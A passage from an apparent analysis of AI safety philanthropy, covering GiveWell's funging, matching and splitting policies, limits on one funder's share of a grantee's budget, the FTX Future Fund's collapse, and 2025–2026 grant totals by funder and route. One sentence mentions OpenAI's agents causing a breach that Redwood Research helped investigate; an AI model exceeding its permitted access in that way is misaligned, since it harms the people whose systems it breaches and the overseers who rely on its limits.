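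The conflict would disappear if Alice valued Bob's second choice as highly as he did, since she would then get 160 whoever paid for X. A reader similarly suggested, in reply to GiveWell, that donors with similar values should let one of them fund the charity and decide together on the next-best use of the other's money. AI safety funders who see their favourite routes as complements share some of this interest, because money that Bob saves and spends on his route also makes Alice's route more valuable.

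GiveWell faced this dilemma in 2014, when a donor privately told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, but the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI, and the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, the total would have been $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, so the donor's gift increased SCI's total by $500,000.

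That compromise depended on the size of the gift, so the donor could not have raised the target by naming a higher ideal total. One reader suggested instead averaging the two sides' ideal totals, weighted by the money each side controlled. But the reader pointed out that a donor who named $25 million would then have raised the target by more than $4 million.

### Funging, matching and splitting

GiveWell could negotiate with one large donor, but not with the many individuals who give each December. Its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) sets out three policies Good Ventures could follow towards these individuals. The table applies each policy to a charity with a gap of $10 million.

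| Good Ventures' policy | Total if others give $4 million | Total if others give $1 million | What an extra dollar from others adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap remains | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Matching: give $1 for each $1 from others | $8 million | $2 million | $2 |
| Splitting: always pay half the gap | $9 million | $6 million | $1 |

*Funging* guarantees that the charity gets what it needs, and Good Ventures spends no more than it has to. But donors who choose one recommended charity over another don't change how much either charity receives in total. GiveWell expected that most people would not notice this on their own, and it did not want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them.

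When a donor's gift leads Good Ventures to give less to the same recipient (funging), the gift still does some good, because Good Ventures can spend what it saves on other grants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who went on to lead Coefficient Giving, thought this was a problem in itself. In a comment that Benjamin Hoffman quotes in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3*, he wrote that those other grants included many controversial ones, and that many donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with them.

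*Matching* gives other donors the strongest reason to contribute, but it lets them decide where the large donor's money goes. If they gave $4 million to work against one route to catastrophe and $1 million to work against another, a one-for-one match would raise the totals to $8 million and $2 million, doubling the gap between them.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving replaced its guaranteed support for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many AI safety grants, with a temporary offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. A comment under *EA Funds organisational update* reports that donors had used up the offer by 21 December, which would have taken $1.75 million in donations. The fund's managers chose the grants, so Coefficient Giving was not following individual donors' choices of project. Coefficient Giving says it has also occasionally offered one-for-one matches to encourage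 AI safety groups to find other donors.

With *splitting*, the large donor decides on its fair share of a funding gap and pays that much whatever others do. Each extra dollar from another donor adds a dollar to the total, so the policy neither rewards nor punishes others for giving. The large donor also keeps control over which gaps it helps to fill, but part of each gap may go unfilled.

GiveWell later asked Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, about splitting. According to *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, he had not come across it before but considered it defensible. The large donor moves first, so thousands of others can see how much is left for them to raise without negotiating. Ali thought donors might take a couple of years to react to funging, just as players in laboratory games take time to settle into an equilibrium. He also said that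 economists had not really studied GiveWell's problem, so his support for splitting rested on general principles rather than tests of the policy.

The same notes describe a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half the gap, wait for other donors, and then fill part of what remained. For example, it could make sure that each charity received at least 80% of what it needed. If others gave $4 million towards the $10 million gap, the total would be $9 million and Good Ventures would add nothing more. If they gave only $1 million, Good Ventures would add $2 million to bring the total to $8 million, and another dollar from anyone else would just save Good Ventures a dollar. Donors would not know in advance which situation they were in.

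### Half of the gap

GiveWell chose splitting for 2015, with an exception for the most valuable opportunities. It wanted Good Ventures to fill all of these "must-fund" gaps, which totaled $24.9 million, because it cared more about filling them than about other donors' incentives. It also added up every gap that looked clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and that would suit individual donors. The total was nearly $89 million. GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give half of this total, about $44.4 million, because that was more than the must-fund amount.

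GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures fill charities' funding gaps in order of priority until it had spent $44.4 million, rather than pay half of each gap. This left individuals to fund the less valuable gaps. GiveWell found that paying half of each gap outside the must-fund group would have led to fairly similar grants that year.

GiveWell chose 50% largely to avoid basing the share on a forecast of what individuals would give, because that would have rewarded donors for giving less.

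### Was half a fair share?

*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* summarizes Hoffman's two main objections. One was that 50% was far too low for a donor as rich as Good Ventures. The other was that GiveWell was treating other donors as opponents before they had done anything wrong.

Hoffman started from the roughly $10 billion that Good Ventures could eventually draw on. Giving away 5% of that a year would come to about $500 million. Other donors gave about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015, so Good Ventures had about 93% (500/540) of the combined capacity. Hoffman thought 2015 had been an unusually good year for publicity, and settled on a fair share "well in excess of 80%".

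This comparison is uneven because the $500 million is what Good Ventures could give to all causes, while the $40 million is only what other donors gave through GiveWell. Good Ventures' fair share would be about 86% if the $40 million was half of those donors' total charitable giving, and about 56% if it was a tenth. Hoffman suggested surveying donors about their total giving, which would have settled this part of the argument.

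In an online reply, Karnofsky questioned basing Good Ventures' share on current giving at all. He expected individual donations to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures always filled the gap. Other donors could also raise a share set this way by giving less. He thought 50% was within the plausible range for a fair long-term share, and that choosing such an obviously arbitrary number would make it clear that GiveWell had not fitted it to a forecast.

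Discussing the charge that splitting was adversarial, Hoffman described the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He suggested that Good Ventures could cooperate by filling the gaps, see whether others also kept giving, and change course if they did not. He hoped that a generous start would encourage others to be generous too. Karnofsky replied that splitting was meant to approximate the result of a friendly discussion, which was impossible with so many people. He also worried that a promise of full funding would be hard to withdraw.

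If the donors are playing chicken, a generous opening is less likely to work than Hoffman hoped. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice loses nothing in the current round by answering Bob's refusal with her own. In chicken, doing so leaves her with 60 instead of the 100 she would get by funding X herself, so Bob may doubt that she will ever punish him. But Alice also has less reason to fear paying alone, since the two donors' payoffs still add up to 260 when she does.

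Other commenters disagreed in similar ways. A consultant for Coefficient Giving argued that if two donors both like a charity but have different second choices, neither should have to fund it alone. Another commenter thought that donors would do just as well on average if each fully funded the best opportunities they found. This is true in the Alice and Bob game if each finds about as many opportunities as the other. It is harder to apply to one foundation and thousands of small donors, because most of the small donors could never fund a whole charity.

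The commenters also disagreed about the facts. A person working for a Coefficient Giving grantee understood that some donors had already stopped giving because they expected Good Ventures to pay for everything. Hoffman replied that if this was true, GiveWell should have said so in 2015, and that donations from other donors seemed to be growing.

Where the displaced money would go also mattered. Karnofsky guessed that if Good Ventures had filled more of the gaps in 2015, its own dollars would have done slightly more good, but other donors' money would have gone to worse uses and cancelled out the gain. One commenter thought that small donors with nothing obvious left to fund might look for new opportunities themselves. That possibility matters especially when routes are complements. If the largest funder fully funded the well-known AI safety groups, smaller donors could concentrate on neglected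 routes, but only if they stayed interested in AI safety and could tell which routes nobody was covering.

Smaller donors may find it hard to learn which opportunities a large funder is considering. Hoffman knew of several people who had hesitated to investigate a giving opportunity because they feared getting in Coefficient Giving's way, and he suggested that it publish lists of the investigations it had planned, started or abandoned. Karnofsky said it had no plans to do this, partly because applicants might count on money that never came. He encouraged people to ask about particular cases instead.

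### Gaps that last longer than a year

Splitting is supposed to ensure that another donor's dollar adds a full dollar. Carl Shulman pointed out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that this can fail if the charity still has the same gap a year later.

Suppose a charity needs $10 million for a single project that can wait, and a foundation pays half of the remaining gap each year. If nobody else gives, the foundation pays $5 million in the first year and $2.5 million in the second. If Bob also gives $1 million in the first year, the remaining gap is $4 million, so the foundation pays only $2 million in the second. Bob's gift has then raised the total by only $500,000, and after the third year by only $250,000. Eventually the foundation saves almost the full $1 million. If the need had existed only in the first year, his gift would have raised the total by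 the full $1 million.

GiveWell had partly accepted this in 2014. It expected that when it updated its estimates of each charity's room for more funding, later donors would cancel out some earlier gifts, and it thought this was acceptable over long periods. In AI safety, a research group's need for next year's salaries is mostly a new gap, so splitting should work fairly well. A secure computing facility that nobody has yet paid for is more like Shulman's case, and so is a group that puts extra donations into its reserves, if funders respond by reducing their next grants.

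### What became of the policy

Good Ventures stopped using the 50% rule for GiveWell's charities in 2016, mainly because its advisers had changed their minds about what else the money could do. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) very tentatively guessed that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give would do more good than a dollar given to those charities now. He imagined four ways this could turn out to be true, such as finding large opportunities to reduce risks from AI, and gave each a 10% chance, which made it 34% likely that at least one would happen. If the last dollar did five times as much good in that case and none otherwise, it would still do about 1.7 times as much good in expectation as a dollar given now.

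This undermines the original example of Alice and Bob. If Alice values her alternative at 1.7 per dollar, she has no reason to fund X even when Bob refuses, and Bob will fund it alone because he still prefers it to his own second choice. Karnofsky nevertheless recommended $50 million for GiveWell's charities that year, partly because he did not want to cut support sharply on the basis of such an unstable view. He still favoured splitting for the hardest coordination problems. But he had set aside only a modest amount of time in 2016 to decide how much to recommend, and spent nearly all of it on coordination. He wished he had spent some of it on the value of the last dollar, which he thought was more important.

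Coefficient Giving replaced a fixed share of the funding gap with fixed budgets. It committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2023 to 2025, then another $175 million for 2026. In July 2026, it announced a much larger amount for that year in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*. It said the increase would help equalize the two organizations' bars, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which each would still make a grant.

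Equalizing cost-effectiveness bars across funders can lead to a mild form of funging. If other donors give GiveWell more, it can fund less cost-effective options, which lowers its bar. Coefficient Giving then has a reason to move some of its money to other health work. This matters little to a donor who likes both portfolios, but a donor who supports only GiveWell's choices loses some influence.

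The announcement acknowledged that additional gifts to GiveWell would now do less good than in recent years, and that it was partly rational for other donors to give elsewhere in response. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised people who give thousands of dollars to carry on as before, but suggested that those who give millions build up other organizations. The author disclosed an interest in one of the alternatives. The post is evidence that informed donors were considering giving elsewhere, but it does not show that they did.

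### A reported case in AI safety

A Coefficient Giving staff member explained in an online discussion that the 50% rule applied only to GiveWell's top charities, not to the organization's grantees in general. In other areas, the organization generally filled the funding gaps it thought important, although it often avoided supplying too large a share of a grantee's budget. This approach did not settle what it should do when another funder acted first.

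An anonymous account on the Effective Altruism Forum describes one such case. According to someone involved in the AI safety project concerned, Coefficient Giving was still considering its application, in late 2022 or early 2023, when the project received $200,000 through one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants. Coefficient Giving then agreed to fund the project's lower budget, minus the $200,000. The forum user who first reported the case, at second hand, had mistakenly written that Coefficient Giving promised a grant and then reduced it by the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered. The user soon posted a correction and apologized for having misunderstood the order of events.

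The applicant still thought this was unfair, because Coefficient Giving could spend the $200,000 it had saved on its own priorities, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid the same amount without increasing the project's total funding. By the applicant's account, Coefficient Giving had also not spoken to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the applicant admitted not making clear that part of the $200,000 was unrestricted and did not have to be spent on the programme Coefficient Giving was funding. A Coefficient Giving staff member could not identify the case, but agreed that in general it was wrong to commit to funding something and then reduce the grant by the full amount another funder gave.

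Full offsetting can be reasonable when a grantee has no use for more money. One AI safety researcher in the discussion had accepted a full offset without complaint because both grants covered the same period of salary. But the researcher worried that routine offsetting would encourage applicants to hide their other funding and discourage other funders from supporting anything Coefficient Giving might pay for.

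A grant evaluator who had worked with the Survival and Flourishing Fund proposed that when two funders disagree about how much an organization should receive, each should pay half of its own preferred total. If one prefers $400,000 and the other $600,000, they pay $200,000 and $300,000, and the organization receives $500,000. Applied to the anonymous case, GiveWell's 2014 compromise over SCI would have had a similar effect. Coefficient Giving would have reduced its grant by $100,000 instead of $200,000, and half of the other funder's money would have increased the project's total funding.

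## Limits on one funder's share of an organization's budget

Coefficient Giving often avoids funding too much of any one AI safety grantee's budget. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. A grantee at that limit can accept more from its largest funder only if others also give more. Coefficient Giving called this an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder unlocks roughly $1 from Good Ventures.

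### Who sets the limits

Few organizations have published an exact limit. GiveWell did so as a grantee in October 2013, when it decided to ask Good Ventures for at most 20% of GiveWell's operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) kept the 20% limit for work on top charities but set a 50% limit for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became Coefficient Giving. The project had grown from a small part of GiveWell's budget to about half of its operating expenses, so the overall limit rose to about 35%.

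Funders sometimes choose what share of an organization's budget to pay. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a 2017 grant to the AI safety nonprofit of that name (MIRI) of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of its annual budget. Open Philanthropy may have had motives besides concern for MIRI's independence. It had given MIRI $500,000 the year before despite strong reservations about its research, and was still sceptical when it increased its support. A funder with such doubts may want other donors to back the work too.

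Karnofsky said in an interview that Open Philanthropy was nervous about supplying more than half of a grantee's budget but had no fixed maximum, and sometimes supplied 95%. It sometimes estimated how much money in the field could support a particular organization, then contributed in proportion to its own share of that money, often about two thirds. He thought that gifts from other donors led Open Philanthropy to give some extra money, though not dollar for dollar.

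### What another donor's dollar unlocks

Suppose a grantee's largest funder may supply at most a share *s* of its budget, and other donors give *x*. The others must then supply at least the share 1 − *s*, so the budget cannot exceed *x* / (1 − *s*). The largest funder's part of that is

largest gift = *x* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

Each extra dollar from the others therefore unlocks *s* / (1 − *s*) dollars.

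| Ceiling on the largest funder | What $1 from others unlocks | Highest possible budget if others give $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $1.25 million |
| One third | $0.50 | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $1 | $2 million |
| 60% | $1.50 | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $4 | $5 million |
| 90% | $9 | $10 million |

Another donor's gift draws extra money from the largest funder only if the ceiling is what limits the largest funder's giving. Suppose a group needs $10 million and others give $6 million. A 50% ceiling would let the largest funder give $6 million, but it gives only the missing $4 million. If someone else gives another dollar, the largest funder gives a dollar less, which is called funging. Before counting on a match, a donor should therefore ask whether the largest funder would give more if the ceiling allowed it.

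A 50% ceiling can restrict a large funder more than GiveWell's policy of paying half of a gap. If other donors had given $1 million towards a $10 million gap, Good Ventures would have paid $5 million under that policy, but a ceiling would have let it pay only $1 million. Under a ceiling, as with a matching offer, the other donors decide where the large funder's money can go.

A ceiling meant to protect a group from losing its largest funder can make the loss of a smaller one worse. Suppose a group receives $5 million from its largest funder and $2.5 million from each of two others. If one of the smaller funders leaves, a strict 50% ceiling forces the largest to cut its grant to $2.5 million. The budget falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the group loses twice what the departing funder gave.

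### The cost to a route that few others fund

A ceiling can do much more damage when routes are complements. Suppose a large funder has $10 million, and others give $9 million to route A and $1 million to route B. Without a ceiling, the large funder can give $1 million to A and $9 million to B, so that each has $10 million. With a 50% ceiling at every organization, it can give B only $1 million, so B has just $2 million. If it gives the other $9 million to A, A has $18 million.

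Under the weakest-link rule, safety falls from 10 to 2. If safety is √(*a* × *b*), it falls from 10 to 6. If the routes are perfect substitutes, so that safety is the average of the two totals, safety stays at 10.

If other funders give *x* to a route, the large funder must be allowed to supply a share of 1 − *x*/*T* to bring the total to *T*. In this example, that share is 90% for B but only 10% for A. A limit on the large funder's share is therefore most restrictive where others contribute the smallest share, and if nobody else funds a route, any limit below 100% prevents the large funder from giving anything.

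Such a limit gives smaller funders more influence, because a large funder at its ceiling cannot undo their attempts to change the mix of work as a flexible one can. If the smaller funders moved $1 million from A to B, B could rise from $2 million to $4 million. If they moved $4 million, A and B could each reach $10 million. They could correct the imbalance themselves if they knew about the ceiling and thought B worth funding, but they may well not do so, for the same reasons they neglected B before.

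The large funder can also pay a big institution to work on B, because these ceilings apply to organizations, not routes. Coefficient Giving has funded research on protecting model weights at the think tank RAND and a test of AI models' hacking abilities at Stanford University. A university could accept $9 million for one laboratory without approaching a 50% ceiling on its whole budget. The laboratory might still depend on that funder as heavily as a small nonprofit would.

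### What the FTX Future Fund's collapse did to grantees

The strongest argument for limits is that a funder can disappear. The FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, launched in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. In June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*).

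Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes a PhD student at Cambridge who started his course in October 2022 expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund. The money had not arrived by November. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left when he could not.

Grantees who had already been paid also risked losing the money, because US bankruptcy law can require people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a filing. One recipient told Reuters about trying to return more than $150,000. The health charity 1Day Sooner told Bloomberg that it had received $350,000 in August and had no immediate plans to spend it.

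FTX's collapse also affected organizations that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building while it worked out how selective it now had to be. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that staff had ranked nearly all the organization's grants in these areas from the previous 18 months. His central estimate was that only about 55% of the money would have met the new standard. He expected total spending to stay level or rise, but more applicants were now competing for it.

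Open Philanthropy helped some of the stranded grantees. It invited applications from those whose work fell within its areas, without promising to fund them, and gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers. Grantees could seek support there because the field had a second large funder, which is an argument for having several funders in the field as well as in each organization's budget.

These cases show serious harm, but not how much better organizations with several funders did. The student's case also has little to do with limits on one funder's share of an organization's budget, because he needed one grant to pay for his whole course. A guarantee that the money was already in a bank account would have helped him more.

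Limiting one funder's share can make an organization less likely to lose its whole budget at once. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. A group's chance of losing everything is 10% with one funder and 1% with two equal funders, though with two it also has an 18% chance of losing half. The expected loss is 10% of the budget either way, so the second funder helps only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. This is often true, since a group that loses half its money can keep its best staff and look for more funding. But if the remaining funder insists on a strict 50% ceiling, that funder will have to leave too.

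The benefit also shrinks when funders get into trouble at the same time, as they did in 2022. Karnofsky listed the fall in the share price of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded, among the reasons for raising Open Philanthropy's funding bar. An organization that had split its budget between Open Philanthropy and FTX would have lost FTX's money just as Open Philanthropy's grants became harder to get.

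A funder can also stop funding an area even if it still has money. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A grantee in one of those areas could lose most of its budget. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees and described the field's reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

### Independence and credibility

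Another of Karnofsky's reasons to avoid being a grantee's only funder was that such a grantee answers to only a few people and may be afraid to displease its funder. That makes it harder for the grantee to challenge the funder's judgement about which routes matter.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the discussion under Beckstead and colleagues' announcement, someone from MIRI wrote that it had often criticized Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder to date, and did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. MIRI's experience may be unusual, and groups that kept quiet out of fear are unlikely to say so in public. In the same discussion, someone from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, said it had preferred money from FTX, which later collapsed, partly because it expected more freedom.

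In policy work, the identity of a funder can matter as much as the amount. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from funders known to be right-of-centre, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows to work on technology policy in Washington, and critics have repeatedly cited its funding as a reason to distrust it. Fortune (2023), citing Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this would draw Congress away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

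Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* recounts how supporters of faster AI development drew attention to links between Democratic staff and AI safety donors. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said that fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funder had an interest. Horizon said that its programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen fellows for their ideology.

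A 50% ceiling would probably not have prevented this criticism, because Open Philanthropy could still have been Horizon's best-known backer. Critics objected to who was paying, and few of their readers would have cared whether the share was 45% or 90%. A limit helps a group's credibility only if it leads the group to find funders its audience trusts, and otherwise leaves it with less money.

### When one funder pays for everything

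Some of the largest recent grants are made without any such limit. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* in July 2026. The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, but it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources after showing that partly automated alignment research works.

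With a 50% ceiling, Resolution would have needed another $160 million from other donors. All the other AI safety funders on Manifund's list gave about $154 million in total in 2025, by Manifund's rough figures. Even if Resolution spread the grant over three years, matching it would have taken about a third of that money each year. Negotiating with several funders would also have taken time, whereas Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. Resolution wants to compete with research teams at AI companies and thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so by its own reasoning a long delay would have been harmful.

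The drawback is that Resolution depends on a single decision by Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving later declines to renew the grant, a replacement funder would have to be very large. The conditions on the $52 million partly protect Coefficient Giving against funding an organization that fails to grow, but they don't protect Resolution if Coefficient Giving leaves.

A strict 50% ceiling could not have worked across the field in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the $554 million on Manifund's list, or 72%. If this had been all the money available and every grantee had kept to the ceiling, Coefficient Giving could have given at most $154 million, and the other $246 million would have had no eligible recipient. The true shares are less certain, because the list counts some money twice and many grantees have other income. Manifund's estimates put Coefficient Giving's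 share at about 56% for 2026, so a 50% limit should now be easier to meet on average, although Coefficient Giving is still almost the only funder on some routes.

An organization can receive a large gift after seeking many smaller ones, as MIRI did. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in MIRI's December fundraiser, and a match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought the total to $3.4 million. The goal was $6 million, so MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million.

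Moskovitz supplied about 61% of the combined $16.3 million in gifts to MIRI. Capping any one funder's share of these gifts at 50% would have cost MIRI $3.7 million. MIRI did not plan to spend the money in one year, and the gifts roughly tripled its reserves, so it should be able to survive for some time even if every donor stopped giving. A large gift paid in advance can therefore make an organization less dependent on its funder's next decision, even though it raises that funder's share of the money.

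### Ways to soften a limit

A funder could let its ceiling vary with the number of other funders available, as Karnofsky's fair-share calculation does. In the example with routes A and B, the large funder has $10 million and the others willing to fund B have $1 million, so the large funder's fair share of B is 10/11, or about 91%. That share is just enough to bring B to $10 million. Karnofsky's objection to Hoffman's proposal also applies here, because other donors can raise the large funder's share by giving less.

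A ceiling could also start high and come down. A new group that needs $4 million a year might let one funder pay all of it in the first year, 75% in the second and 50% in the third. It would then need $1 million from other donors in the second year and $2 million in the third. EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, began to move away from Open Philanthropy after relying on it for its entire operations budget. For a neglected route, however, a fixed timetable is risky, because the only funder would gradually withdraw even if no other donor appeared. It would be safer to lower the ceiling only after others had committed money.

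If the main worry is sudden closure, a funder can address it directly by paying in advance, helping the grantee build a reserve, or promising long notice, as MacArthur gave in nuclear security. A one-year reserve costs as much as a year's budget, but the funder pays for it only once.

Large funders can also find new donors for the groups they support. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice as much in 2025. Forethought, a research group, reported that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy had endorsed it and were recommending it to other donors. New donors found this way can bring a group within a share limit without making it much more independent. If several of them rely on Coefficient Giving's advice, the group could lose them all if Coefficient Giving changed its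 mind. A similar problem arises when funders give through one another. Part of Resolution's grant is for supporting other organizations, which will then have an additional funder, but the money will still come from Coefficient Giving.

Many of the new donors' fortunes also depend on AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

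An organization that split its budget evenly between Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and a group of Anthropic employees would be well under a 50% ceiling on any one funder's share, but a crash in AI share prices could still hurt all three funders at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI too, and asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

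## Grant records: which funders support which routes

AI safety funders sort their grants by programme or kind of work, so nobody can simply look up how much money goes towards preventing each route to catastrophe. But their announcements show roughly how much each funder gives, what it prefers to pay for and which groups it leaves to other funders.

### Sums by funder

In the table below, the figures for Coefficient Giving come from its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The 2025 figure for Jaan Tallinn's main grant round comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The information on Humanity AI, which pays for community projects, comes from its 2026 call for grants, and the rest comes from Manifund's compilation.

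| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Main work in this area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion | Technical safety, security, bringing people into the field |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September | Reducing biological risk |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | About $350 million | Projects it recommends to large donors, plus its own funds |
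| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20 million to $40 million | Policy, technical research, forecasting, some biosecurity |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Academic research |
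| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | No estimate | Urgent funding gaps |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No estimate | Small grants to individuals and new projects |
| Humanity AI | No figure | $10 million in one call | Education, work, the arts |

Some of these figures are little more than guesses. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, and Manifund doubled the difference to estimate the total for 2026. Manifund based its $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, comes from a job advertisement, and Macroscopic also supports animal welfare. Even for Coefficient Giving, Manifund counted $400 million in public AI safety grants for 2025, while Coefficient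 Giving reports $351 million, probably because they differ on which grants count as AI safety.

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The figures also mix promises with payments. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which cover several years. About $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

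Manifund's list omits whole categories of spending. It has no row for the Astralis Foundation, the ARM Fund or the UK government, which helps pay for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. In *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund says it looks for risky bets with large possible payoffs, such as a niche policy proposal that governments might completely ignore or adopt.

The list also leaves out political money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round.

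The largest omission is probably companies' spending on their own safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because it also has commercial value. Companies also give help in kind. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, training and support for people who protect essential services. Because OpenAI sets the prices of its own products, this $1 billion does not belong in a total of cash grants.

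### What each route receives

Loss of control seems to attract the largest grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also gave an initial $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Together, these come to about $240 million, compared with the roughly $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to all of biosecurity by September. AI companies also spend an unknown amount on their own research into loss of control.

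Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have kept pace with its AI safety grants. It committed between five and six times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at their current rate for the rest of 2026, the ratio will fall to between four and five.

The larger worry about biosecurity is how much of its money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and about $750,000 for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Together, these recommendations made up 7% of the round, but were equal to less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity that year. If Coefficient Giving left, the Survival and Flourishing Fund could replace very little of the lost money. The OpenAI Foundation might replace more, since biosecurity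 is one of its priorities, and governments also pay for defences against disease.

Money for protecting model weights is the hardest to trace. Coefficient Giving has supported research on it at two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million for RAND's centre on technology and security policy, which also works on many other topics. Neither funder reports a separate total for preventing the theft of weights. Small grants don't necessarily mean this route is neglected, because AI companies have commercial reasons to guard their own models. Philanthropy is more likely to be needed for protections that would cost a company more than the theft would, even though the theft could endanger everyone.

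The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list gives a rough idea of policy's share of funding. Seventeen of its grantees work mainly on AI policy, law or standards, and they account for about $9.9 million, or 29% of the round. The largest of these grants was $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was about four times the 17 grants combined, so one of the biggest known sums for AI policy came from a company that the policies would regulate.

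Much of the money isn't tied to a single route. In late 2024, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team wrote that most of its AI funding had gone to training people and to basic research, because it was very unsure which risks were worst and what would reduce them. For a funder in that position, training a researcher who might later work on weight security or alignment is a sensible hedge. But this leaves the balance between routes to the researchers, who may all prefer the same one.

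A portfolio can be balanced even if its routes receive unequal sums. Under the product rule, the next dollar should go where it raises the chance of safety by the largest proportion, and a route with little money may already have good odds or may need only a few specialists. The records show which routes depend on particular funders much more clearly than whether any route is underfunded.

### Why funders choose different work

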